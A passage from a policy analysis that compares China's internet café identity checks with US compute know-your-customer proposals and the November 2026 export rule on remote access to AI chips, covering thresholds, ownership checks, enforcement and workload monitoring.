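The sorting step matters most because a customer who passes as American skips the later steps. The definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States, so a foreign student in Boston would qualify. The proposal uses the same definition of a beneficial owner as Egan and Heim, with its 25 percent threshold. If five investors living abroad each owned 20 percent of a company registered in Delaware and hired an American to run it, none of them would reach the threshold, and the provider could treat the company as American unless one of them had substantial control. The department asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean.

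The department left out national identity numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. In this respect, its proposal would require less than Egan and Heim ask for, and less than a Chinese café clerk requires when checking an identity card.

#### Reports to the government

Each provider would have to certify its identification programme to the department every year. The certificate would include the number of its customers, a list of its foreign resellers, and the number of foreign accounts it could not verify, with a date for closing each one. The department could require a provider to supply a copy of its programme within ten days and could request an audit.

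Providers would also have to certify their foreign resellers' programmes. A provider would have to end its relationship with a reseller within 30 days of knowing that the reseller had not fixed a faulty programme. This would make providers responsible for checking their resellers, much as China made internet companies responsible for refusing connections to cafés without the required papers.

A separate requirement would give providers 15 days to report any transaction that could allow a foreign customer to train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and its beneficial owners, estimate the number of operations in the training run, and give the expected start and end dates. It would also describe how the customer protects the finished model and list any relevant security breaches from the past four years. The proposal sets no compute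 threshold, but the department planned to announce one separately.

In one of the proposal's examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The investor would have to report the deal if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a model that meets the proposal's conditions. Another example concerns a model that at first seems too small to meet the conditions but turns out during training to meet them. Providers would have to report only what they know, but "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. It remains unclear how much a provider would have to ask a customer whose work it cannot see.

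#### Special measures, exemptions and penalties

The Secretary of Commerce could also restrict or ban accounts through two special measures. One would apply to foreign customers in a country from which a significant number of people used or resold American cloud services for cyberattacks. The other would apply to a particular foreign person with a record of doing so. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. Providers would have 180 days to comply, which is a long time if, as the department points out, hackers can quickly replace their servers.

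A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. The department would consider whether the provider took part in a consortium that shared data on abuse, and whether it volunteered evidence to criminal investigators. An exempt provider would still have to report large training runs.

The maximum civil penalty would be $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Wilful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. A Chinese café that skips identity checks can be fined at most 15,000 yuan (about $2,000) and can also lose its permit.

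### Beside the café rule

| | Café rule (Article 23) | Egan and Heim, 2023 | US proposal, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is checked | Every customer | Companies, their key staff and beneficial owners | Foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners |
| At what size | Any visit | Above a compute threshold | Any account, including free trials |
| What is logged | Identity and "relevant log-on information" | Identity, compute used, stated purpose, refusals | Identity, payment, network addresses and access times |
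| For how long | At least 60 days | Not specified | At least two years after the account closes or is last used |
| Who may see it | Culture department and police, on lawful inquiry | The provider, and the government for high-risk customers | Provider's staff who need to, and others where the law allows |

The American retention period is longer than it looks. If a customer keeps an account for three years, the provider must hold the sign-up details for at least five. A nine-week delay could leave the police with an empty café register but would hardly affect access to these details.

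The 2024 proposal is closer to the café rule than Egan and Heim's scheme is, because it has no threshold and exists mainly to help investigators find people. Its basic customer record does not include the number of chips, which the government would learn only from the separate reports on training runs. Without those reports, the rule would do little to help identify who is building a powerful model.

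Providers would not need a licence, but a new provider would have to notify the department of its identification programme before opening accounts for foreign customers. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. The department could fine a provider that ignored the rules, but it could not revoke a permit as a Chinese culture department can.

### What became of the proposals

The proposal has not taken effect. The public comment period ended on 29 April 2024, and the i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, was among the objectors. AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and there is no sign that the Commerce Department has finalised it.

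President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but Order 13984 remains in effect. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended the emergency underlying Order 13984 for another year and still lists the order among the steps taken under it. The Commerce Department could therefore still finalize the basic identity checks. It would need another legal basis to require reports on AI training and checks by foreign resellers, because those instructions came from the revoked order.

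Since then, most activity has come through export controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule also added a warning sign for IaaS providers to the department's existing "Know Your Customer" guidance for exporters, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster.

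In May 2025 the department also published new guidance on warning signs for exporters, such as a data centre that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it was ordering. In a related statement, the department warned that cloud providers might need a licence if they knew a customer based in China was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. These documents explained how existing export rules applied, and did not require providers to identify every customer. The department does not appear to have withdrawn them.

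The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left some exporters unsure which older rules still applied. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department clarified one of them on 31 May 2026. Under that rule, exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply advanced chips to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, wherever the subsidiary operates. An exporter therefore has to know who owns the buyer, although the buyer may not be the one who uses the chip.

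A January 2026 rule on chip exports to China and Macau deals with the user more directly. Under a licence condition in the Federal Register (2026), the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. This requires companies to check their compute customers, but only if they receive chips under such a licence.

Congress has considered a broader change, the Remote Access Security Act, which would require foreign entities to have an export licence before using controlled items through a cloud network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act* records that a Senate version, introduced in December 2025, went to the Banking Committee.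 The House bill was sent to the same committee and was still there in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on it since. If it has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Providers would need to identify foreign customers to comply with the licence requirement, but the details would depend on what the department required.

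The European Union regulates the developer instead of the compute provider. The draft AI Act had no compute threshold when Egan and Heim wrote, but under the final law, developers have had to notify the European Commission since August 2025 of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Act does not require compute providers to check who these developers are, so the Commission relies largely on developers to report themselves. The UK appears to require neither notification by developers nor identity checks by providers. Of these governments, only China's has a general identity check in force for people who rent servers.

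## The US rule of November 2026: ownership checks as a condition for chips

The US Commerce Department never finalised its plan to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but since 19 November 2026 it has regulated some rented compute through export licences for chips. Anyone who sends advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad needs a licence if they know the data centre will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. To find out whether a shipment needs a licence, chip sellers and data centres have to check who owns their customers.

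### Why renting a chip was not an export

The route is indirect because of the department's earlier legal opinions. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, advised in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that a company providing computing capacity over a network was not exporting anything. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that data centres could therefore give remote access to customers in places where shipping the same chips would require a licence. The bureau also took the view that no export had occurred if a foreign user could run a program on an American server but not download it.

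This mattered much more after the chip controls of October 2022. A Chinese company that could not buy 2,000 chips could rent them in Malaysia, train a model on them and download it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies that want to get around the controls.

The new rule leaves the old opinions largely in place. The department used an end-use control, which makes the export of a chip depend on what the exporter knows about how somebody will use it. It did not declare that renting out compute is an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows the bureau's earlier position without overturning it. Rentals below the rule's threshold are still outside this control.

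### Megaspeed and the making of the rule

By the autumn of 2026, Megaspeed International had become the main example of the problem. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, an Associated Press report, describes it as a Singapore company that supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China itself. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before the rule appeared, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead Megaspeed.

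The suspected diversion of chips, still unproven, was already illegal, while renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company was generally legal. A rule on remote access covers such rentals, and would stop smuggling only if the new customer checks happened to expose it.

Work on the rule began before Huang's resignation. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* reported in August that a small group in the administration was drafting it. The department released the text on 16 November, the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

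### What section 744.24 requires

The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export rules. Its official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's terminology. Under the new section, a company needs a licence if four things are true:

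- **Item.** It is supplying advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or related software or technology.
- **Transaction.** It is exporting the item from the US, re-exporting it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a foreign country.
- **Customer.** The item will go into a data centre that serves an entity with its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or one whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Russia and Iran.
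- **Volume.** The data centre will give such customers access to more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip power.

The company must also have "knowledge" of these facts at the time of the transaction. As in the 2024 proposal, this includes being aware of a high probability that they are true. A seller who asks sensible questions, gets a false answer and has no reason to doubt it has probably not broken this part of the rule.

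The restriction depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, not, as Johnson describes it, on whether the data centre is in an embargoed country. It can therefore apply to a data centre in France. The rule also covers indirect access, so a customer in France that sublets its chips to a company in Shanghai can trigger the licence requirement.

Suppose an American company ships servers to a distributor in Singapore, which sends them on to a data centre in Malaysia. The first shipment is an export and the second a re-export. A year later, the data centre reassigns the servers from one customer, a local bank, to another, a Chinese AI company. That counts as a transfer within Malaysia because the use has changed, and the data centre needs a licence if the volume is above the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company holding the chips had no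 part in the original sale. The rule also covers chips in foreign-made servers, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content does not apply.

The US therefore now claims some control over chips after their sale abroad, but it still relies on the data centre to report the change or on someone else to notice it.

#### Due diligence on owners

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed places. These checks are wider than the licence test. For example, if a Chinese investor holds 30 percent of a Singapore start-up, the start-up does not necessarily have a Chinese parent company, but the data centre must identify the investor and whoever holds the other 70 percent to find out.

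Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, do not need a licence. The bureau says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exclusion covers a large, ordinary use of AI chips, but it depends on what the customer is doing, which a provider of raw compute often cannot see. A customer could use 3,000 chips to train a recommender in March and a language model in April, and the provider would see no difference on the bill.

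#### Deadlines and the five countries

Data centres that were already providing this much compute to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". The rule is not a ban, because the bureau will consider each application on its merits. The bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the 90 days run out, so existing providers may have to apply before they know whether the comments have changed the rule.

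A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US are exempt if the supplier files certain reports. The licence requirement fills a gap in section 744.24, since an exporter has to apply even if it knows nothing about a Malaysian data centre's customers.

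### Data centres inside the United States

The official text is inconsistent about the location of the data centres. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", while its background section refers to data centres "wherever located", which might seem to include those in the United States, such as in Virginia.

The rule almost certainly does not cover chips sold to data centres in the United States, because it applies only when chips leave the country, move between foreign countries or change use within a foreign country. None of these happens when Nvidia sells chips to a data centre in Virginia, so the sale needs no licence under section 744.24, even if every customer of the data centre is Chinese. The phrase "wherever located" presumably means any foreign country, friendly or not.

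A Chinese company may therefore need no licence under this rule to rent 2,000 chips in Virginia, while a data centre in Malaysia needs one to rent the same chips to that company. Other restrictions could still apply in Virginia, for example if the provider knew that the model was for military intelligence. American investigators can get a court order against a data centre on US soil much more easily than against one in Malaysia. But in January 2021 the US government was worried about foreign customers of American servers, and the new rule does not help to identify them.

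The Remote Access Security Act, still before the Senate, could close this gap. The Institute for Security and Technology says the bill aims to bring some foreign access to compute in the US under export controls. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* lists two Republicans and two Democrats among the senators backing the Senate version. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which also reports opposition from industry groups and foreign governments.

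### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

About 760 H100s therefore reach the threshold. That is a small cluster by the standards of leading AI developers. To see how small, take a training run of 10^26 operations, ten times the size at which developers must notify the European Commission. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP is equal to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If the chips run at 40 percent utilisation:

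10^26 ÷ (7.5 × 10^17 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10.5 years

Finishing the same run in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, or 38 times the threshold.

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia rates its B200 at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. The later B300, in the version sold in Nvidia's GB300 servers, is only slightly faster at 16 bits, at about 2,500 trillion, but it can do 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. When a chip's score varies with bit length, US rules use the highest score.

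| Chip | TPP | Chips at the threshold | Time for 10^26 operations at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | About 760 | 10.5 years |
| B200 | 36,000 | About 330 | 10.5 years |
| B300 (in GB300 servers) | 60,000 | 200 | About 16 years |

Training time is the same on the H100 and the B200 because the threshold limits the total speed of the chips, however many are used. It is longer on the B300 because that chip gets its high score from 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. Developers who train partly in 8-bit arithmetic could finish sooner, and those who use it throughout could finish in about half the time on H100s.

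#### Capacity and total operations

Egan and Heim's threshold, by contrast, was a total that a customer would reach over time. In the earlier example, a customer with 4,000 chips reached it on day 73. Under the November 2026 rule, the same customer would be more than five times over the limit on the first day, and the provider would know this from the order. This is an advantage because the government can refuse a licence before training begins.

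A capacity limit takes no account of how long the customer keeps the chips, however. At 40 percent utilisation:

- 2,000 H100s for one day perform about 7 × 10^22 operations, and are above the threshold.
- 700 H100s for one year perform about 9 × 10^24 operations, and are below it.

The second customer does nearly 130 times as much computing and comes close to the EU's notification threshold without triggering section 744.24. Whether this matters depends on what the US wants to prevent. If it wants to prevent a model that rivals the best American ones, a year is a long time to spend on a run of that size. The limit also covers chips that run finished models, which Egan and Heim left out. Capacity is arguably the better measure for those chips, since it determines how many users or AI agents a company can serve at once.

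A customer could instead rent 700 chips from each of several data centres. The rule partly prevents this by adding together "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Two neighbouring buildings that run as one cluster clearly count, but rival companies' data centres connected only by a common customer probably do not. A training run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need at least 39 of these unlinked data centres, each just under the limit, and training one model across that many sites would be slow and awkward. Splitting is much easier for a company that only wants to run a finished model, because each site can serve its own users.

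It also matters whether the threshold applies to each customer or to all of them combined. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 100 H100s in the same data centre, none comes near 12,000,000 TPP alone, but together they have about 15,800,000. The bureau's background section refers to computing power provided to "an entity", which suggests a limit for each customer. Morrison Foerster writes of "companies" and suggests that operators consider keeping the compute that serves customers from the listed places separate, which would make more sense if the limit applied to those customers combined. The firm identifies the threshold and the method of adding up use as key issues for industry to raise in its comments.

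### Who owns the customer and who sits at the machine

The rule is a kind of KYC requirement, but it depends on which company is at the top of the customer's corporate structure. Under section 744.24, the nationality of the engineer who logs in does not matter. A café clerk in China, by contrast, had to establish which person was about to use a machine, regardless of who employed them.

If the Singapore subsidiary of an AI company in Hangzhou rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia, the data centre has to trace the ownership back to Hangzhou and apply for a licence. If a Chinese engineer at a French company does the same work on the same chips, the licence requirement does not apply unless the French company is acting for somebody in a listed country. In both cases, the café rule would have required the identity card of the engineer using the chips, but it would not have put the Hangzhou company on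 record.

An ownership check suits the US government's purpose of keeping large amounts of compute from a class of companies, which does not require knowing which employee typed a command. But it would be little use for tracing a cyberattack from a rented server. Police looking for the equivalent of the café customer in seat 37 would learn who owned the account holder, and would then have to ask the company who was logged in.

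The two rules also carry different penalties. The Chinese government could license internet cafés because they were in China. The US cannot issue operating licences to data centres in Malaysia, so it uses its control over the supply of chips. A café that lost its permit had to close, whereas a data centre that breaks the American rule keeps its existing chips but risks losing access to the next generation. That may be nearly as serious as closure for a large provider that replaces its chips every few years. The threat is much weaker for a provider that plans to wear out its current chips and leave the business, or to buy Chinese chips next time.

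The rule's force therefore depends on American chips remaining better or easier to get than the alternatives. China's culture departments faced no such competition, because internet cafés could not get the permit anywhere else.

### Objections to the rule

Some of the criticism concerns who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) said they had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. This could be a sign of poor drafting, since the bureau has the most experience of what exporters can check. It could also mean that other parts of the government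 thought the bureau was moving too slowly. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* noted shortly before the release that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics.

The rule is 132 pages long and took effect without the usual prior notice and comment. Johnson reports that the department relied on a 2018 export control law to skip that step. The department had a reasonable case for moving quickly, because a company that expected to lose access could have rented as much compute as possible during a long consultation. But the rule's threshold and aggregation method took effect before the department had heard from the companies that must apply them.

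Morrison Foerster also says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave remote access to companies from the listed places. These assertions imply that some of those projects may have been unlawful from the start, which is a concern for providers that relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014.

One objection to the rule's scope is that it exempts data centres in the US, which are a large part of the market. Another is that the government's policy on chip sales complicates the rule's purpose. Since January 2026 the US has been willing to license some sales to China of the H200, a chip with the same TPP as the H100. The policy published in the Federal Register limits shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to own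 1,000 H200s while a Malaysian data centre is refused permission to rent it the same number. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that these sales create ambiguity and give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have. In the policy's defence, both sales and rentals now require a licence, so the government can see and limit them, and the newest chips are still not approved for sale to China.

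The rule may also go too far. Egan and Heim warned that a blanket ban would drive Chinese customers elsewhere, and the rule could have the same effect. It is milder than a ban because it has a threshold, excludes recommenders and allows licences case by case. But if the bureau refuses nearly every application, the rule will affect large customers much as a ban would.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed a gap that China had exploited for years. The rule does close the legal gap on overseas data centres, but whether it closes the gap in practice depends on enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May, before the rule existed, that controls on cloud access would be only as good as their scope and the technical strength of their enforcement.

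Enforcement looks like the weakest part of the rule. The US relies on foreign data centres to investigate customers whose money they want, and a customer can hide its parent behind a shell company. The bureau says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, stricter chip licensing or a lower status under US export controls. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could go on the Entity List or face temporary export bans.

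This resembles the Chinese government's problem with local officials who protected unlicensed cafés, except that Malaysia and Singapore are sovereign states with their own interests in a profitable industry. The threats might persuade the two governments to inspect data centres themselves, which would do more for enforcement than anything the US can do from a distance. But the threats might equally encourage the two countries to buy some of their chips from China.

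## Whether renting compute is like using an internet café

The US rule of November 2026 starts with the company at the top of a customer's ownership structure, whereas the café rule started with the person at the keyboard. That difference is a reason to question the second premise, that renting compute is like using an internet café in the respects that matter. The comparison works fairly well for someone who rents a few chips for a weekend, but poorly for a company that rents thousands to train a frontier model. Some of the differences, though, make that company easier to regulate than a café customer was.

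### Physical presence

Café customers had to turn up in person, so the clerk could compare a face with an identity card, staff could walk round the room, and local police could reach the customer. A compute customer may be on another continent. Several people may share the login, or a program may start jobs unattended.

Renting compute is still somewhat like using an internet café. Both kinds of operator can end a customer's session, and the face scans at Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom serve roughly the same purpose as a conscientious café clerk's ID check, though they normally happen once per account rather than on every visit.

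Because they came in person, customers could also see the café. People who rent a chip through an online marketplace cannot inspect the machine, so they have to trust the provider about which chip it is and which country it is in. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The renter runs small programs that time how fast each part of the chip responds, to produce a kind of fingerprint, and measures network delays to estimate roughly where the machine is. On one consumer chip, the fingerprint barely changed during six hours at full load. If renters need such methods to locate their machine, some of them presumably don't know which country's rules apply to it.

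Unlike an internet café customer, someone renting compute doesn't stand in front of a clerk, which weakens the identity check. It may not weaken it by much, because café customers also borrowed identity cards, even with a clerk in front of them.

### Individuals and companies

A café customer was a person with an identity card, but the biggest compute customers are companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI chips. They rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Those providers would learn nothing new about who OpenAI is from an identity check.

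Even a much smaller order costs more than most people can afford. A manager at the reseller World Wide Technology puts the price of renting 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips for one year at about $45 million, or $5 per chip-hour (quoted in Haranas and Martin, 2026, *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals*).

Single chips, though, are cheap enough for almost anyone to rent. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a marketplace that listed H100s at $2.15 an hour. Another marketplace, Vast.ai, claims in *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue* to have more than 120,000 customers. Many of them are probably individuals or very small firms. Most compute customers may therefore be rather like café customers, even though companies rent most of the chip-hours.

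A regulator worried about hackers should care about the number of customers, and checking each person's identity as internet cafés do would address much of that worry. The café rules offer little help with frontier models, where the regulator should care about chip-hours, because Decree 363 was written for customers who were people and so had no need to cover who controlled them.

### What the operator can see

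Café staff could read the screen, and the café's router handled every connection a customer made. A compute provider sees much less of what its customers do. Besides billing data, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists power draw and network bandwidth use among the things providers already record, but these two measures mostly show how hard the chips are working.

Researchers are trying to work out from such readings what the chips are doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites work by Rahman and Tajdari, who reached 98 percent accuracy in classifying workloads from readings taken on nine types of chip. That sounds high, but hidden training runs would be rare. Suppose that a provider has 10,000 jobs, that 10 of them are hidden training runs, and that the classifier is right 98 percent of the time about both kinds:

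Real alarms: 10 × 0.98 ≈ 10

False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Only about one alarm in 21 would be real. A provider could accept that if it responded to each alarm with a phone call, but not if it cut the customer off. The calculation assumes that customers don't try to disguise their work, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who do.

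*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* describes a method in which the operator declares what a chip will run, and an outside verifier records the current the chip draws during that work, using a probe clamped to the supply cable. The verifier later flags anything that departs from the recording. The verifier has the advantage of not having to anticipate every way of disguising a workload. But the method seems better suited to a closely supervised data centre than to a cloud whose customers change their software every day.

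The usage log carries over to rented compute better than the patrol. Cafés and compute providers both have fairly reliable records of time used because they bill for it. For compute, time multiplied by the number of chips is close to what a regulator of frontier training wants to know, whereas a customer could have spent two hours at a café doing anything. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that providers log all access under verified identities and check those identities against global watchlists. This is close to the system that Beijing's card scanners made possible in 2008.

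### Number and size of operators

China had well over 100,000 internet cafés, many of them unlicensed. Cloud computing is far more concentrated. Synergy Research Group put worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure at $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

| Provider | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
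| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The five together had 69 percent in both years. These figures cover all cloud computing, so they are only a rough guide to AI. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI chip compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These companies use some of it themselves instead of renting it out, and the estimate misses some other owners. Still, a regulator who dealt with half a dozen companies would reach most of the market.

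The rest of the market has many small firms and is growing quickly. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) tracked 323 specialist GPU clouds ("neoclouds") in September 2026, reviewed 77 of them and gave 19 a good rating. The previous edition, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), tracked 209 and rated 84. Those 84 covered 95 percent of the market by volume, so the other 125 had only about 5 percent between them. *Neocloud providers becoming a force in AI cloud market* (Gibson, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner that neoclouds will have 20 percent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, though much of that may go to big ones like CoreWeave.

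Small hosts tend to ask customers fewer questions. According to Saturn Cloud, a vendor with an interest in the comparison, Amazon customers who want H100s often have to explain their plans in a support ticket and wait days or weeks, while customers of a typical neocloud sign up, add a payment method and start within minutes. The big clouds may be doing this more to ration chips than to vet customers. Vast.ai requires people who offer machines to verify their identity, but that check doesn't identify the people who rent them. A few hosts advertise their lack of checks, as PerLod Hosting does in *Anonymous GPU Hosting With Crypto Payments*.

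Marketplaces and resellers add another layer between the customer and the data centre. The marketplace SemiAnalysis tested offered 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers. The firm rented two machines there and found them in the data centres of two other companies, one in Montreal and one in Melbourne. The equivalent would be a café owner renting out seats in somebody else's café, which is not how internet cafés worked.

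Even so, there are few enough operators to inspect. In 2004 Chinese inspectors made 1.8 million visits, about 16 per café. Inspecting all 323 neoclouds at the same rate would take about 5,200 visits. Providers also have less reason to cheat while chips are scarce. A café owner with empty seats lost a fee by turning a teenager away, but a provider with a waiting list can replace a doubtful customer the same day. Providers would have more reason to cheat if supply caught up with demand.

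This difference from the café trade makes compute easier to regulate, at least for large training runs that small hosts cannot supply. Small hosts can supply somebody who needs only eight chips, so that part of the market looks more like China's café trade in 2002.

### The reach of one country's law

A café's owner, machines and customers were all in China, so one government could regulate every part of the transaction. With rented compute, the provider may be American, the data centre may be in Malaysia, and the customer may be a Singapore company with a Chinese parent.

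Despite this, the US has considerable reach, because American companies own most of the compute and design most of the chips that others rent out. Nvidia has begun to check the companies that buy its chips, much as internet providers had to check the cafés' papers. On 30 November 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool verifies the location and identity of chips, and already monitors more than 100,000 of them.

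Nvidia also demands neoclouds' customer lists, with each customer's capacity needs, before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). Some sellers go further and will not supply a neocloud if any of its capacity goes to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report relayed in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The US rule itself applies only above 12,000,000 TPP.

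These measures extend American reach, but they have limits that a café licence did not. The accuracy of a customer list depends on the neocloud's own checks, and Nvidia can't tell who is logged in to a chip just because it knows the chip is still in Kuala Lumpur. The comparison with internet cafés holds in part, since one country can influence most of the market, but it has to do much of this through a supplier.

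### Where refused customers can go

Someone turned away from a café could try another one or use a friend's computer, and a few years later could go online by phone. These alternatives were legal and kept getting cheaper.

A customer who is refused a large amount of compute can buy chips, smuggle them, use Chinese ones or find a host in another country. All of these take time or a lot of money, so a refusal should hurt more than it did at a café. Early evidence supports this. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Delayed deals may still go ahead elsewhere, though.

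The same firm estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is more than a million chips. Training a model with 10^26 operations in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s, so even if the estimate is ten times too high, China has enough smuggled chips for several such runs at once. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the rule by training their models in China and running them abroad.

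For an ordinary company, the substitutes for rented compute are therefore worse than home internet was as a substitute for the café, but this is not true for the well-funded Chinese developers that the US most wants to stop. The café comparison is also close for people who need little compute, since they can often use another host or a gaming computer at home.

### Five customers

Under the café model, a licensed provider checks every user's identity, however small the order, and logs each session. Under the threshold model, which follows Egan and Heim, the provider does nothing until a customer approaches 10^25 operations, then looks into the customer's owners and purpose and watches for unusual use. The examples that follow apply both models to particular customers to show how they differ, assuming 40 percent utilisation.

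#### A student rents eight chips

Renting eight H100s for a weekend costs about $830 at the marketplace price of $2.15 an hour each. Under the café model, the student's name would be on file. If somebody later reported an attack from that machine's address, the police could trace it to the student, much as they could trace a message to seat 37, but the record wouldn't alert them to misuse that nobody reported.

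The threshold model does not cover a student who rents eight H100s, because those chips would need 99 years to perform 10^25 operations. This exclusion is deliberate and sensible if the aim is to find frontier developers, but it is a serious gap if the aim is to catch hackers, because eight chips can run a capable open model.

#### A subsidiary rents a thousand chips for an undisclosed parent

When a subsidiary rents compute, a café-style identity check would record the engineer who logs in, or perhaps the subsidiary's legal representative. Either person would have genuine documents, but the record would not name the parent company.

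The threshold model is built around the right question, but its check may come late. A thousand B300s working at 16 bits reach 10^25 operations on day 116, and the first warning comes at the halfway point, on day 58. A customer who finishes in three months gets a warning but might never face the full check. That check would identify the parent only if the ownership papers are accurate. The November 2026 rule would cover this order from the first day, because a thousand B300s are five times its limit, but only if the data centre is abroad and the parent has its headquarters in a listed country.

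#### A reseller knows only its own customers

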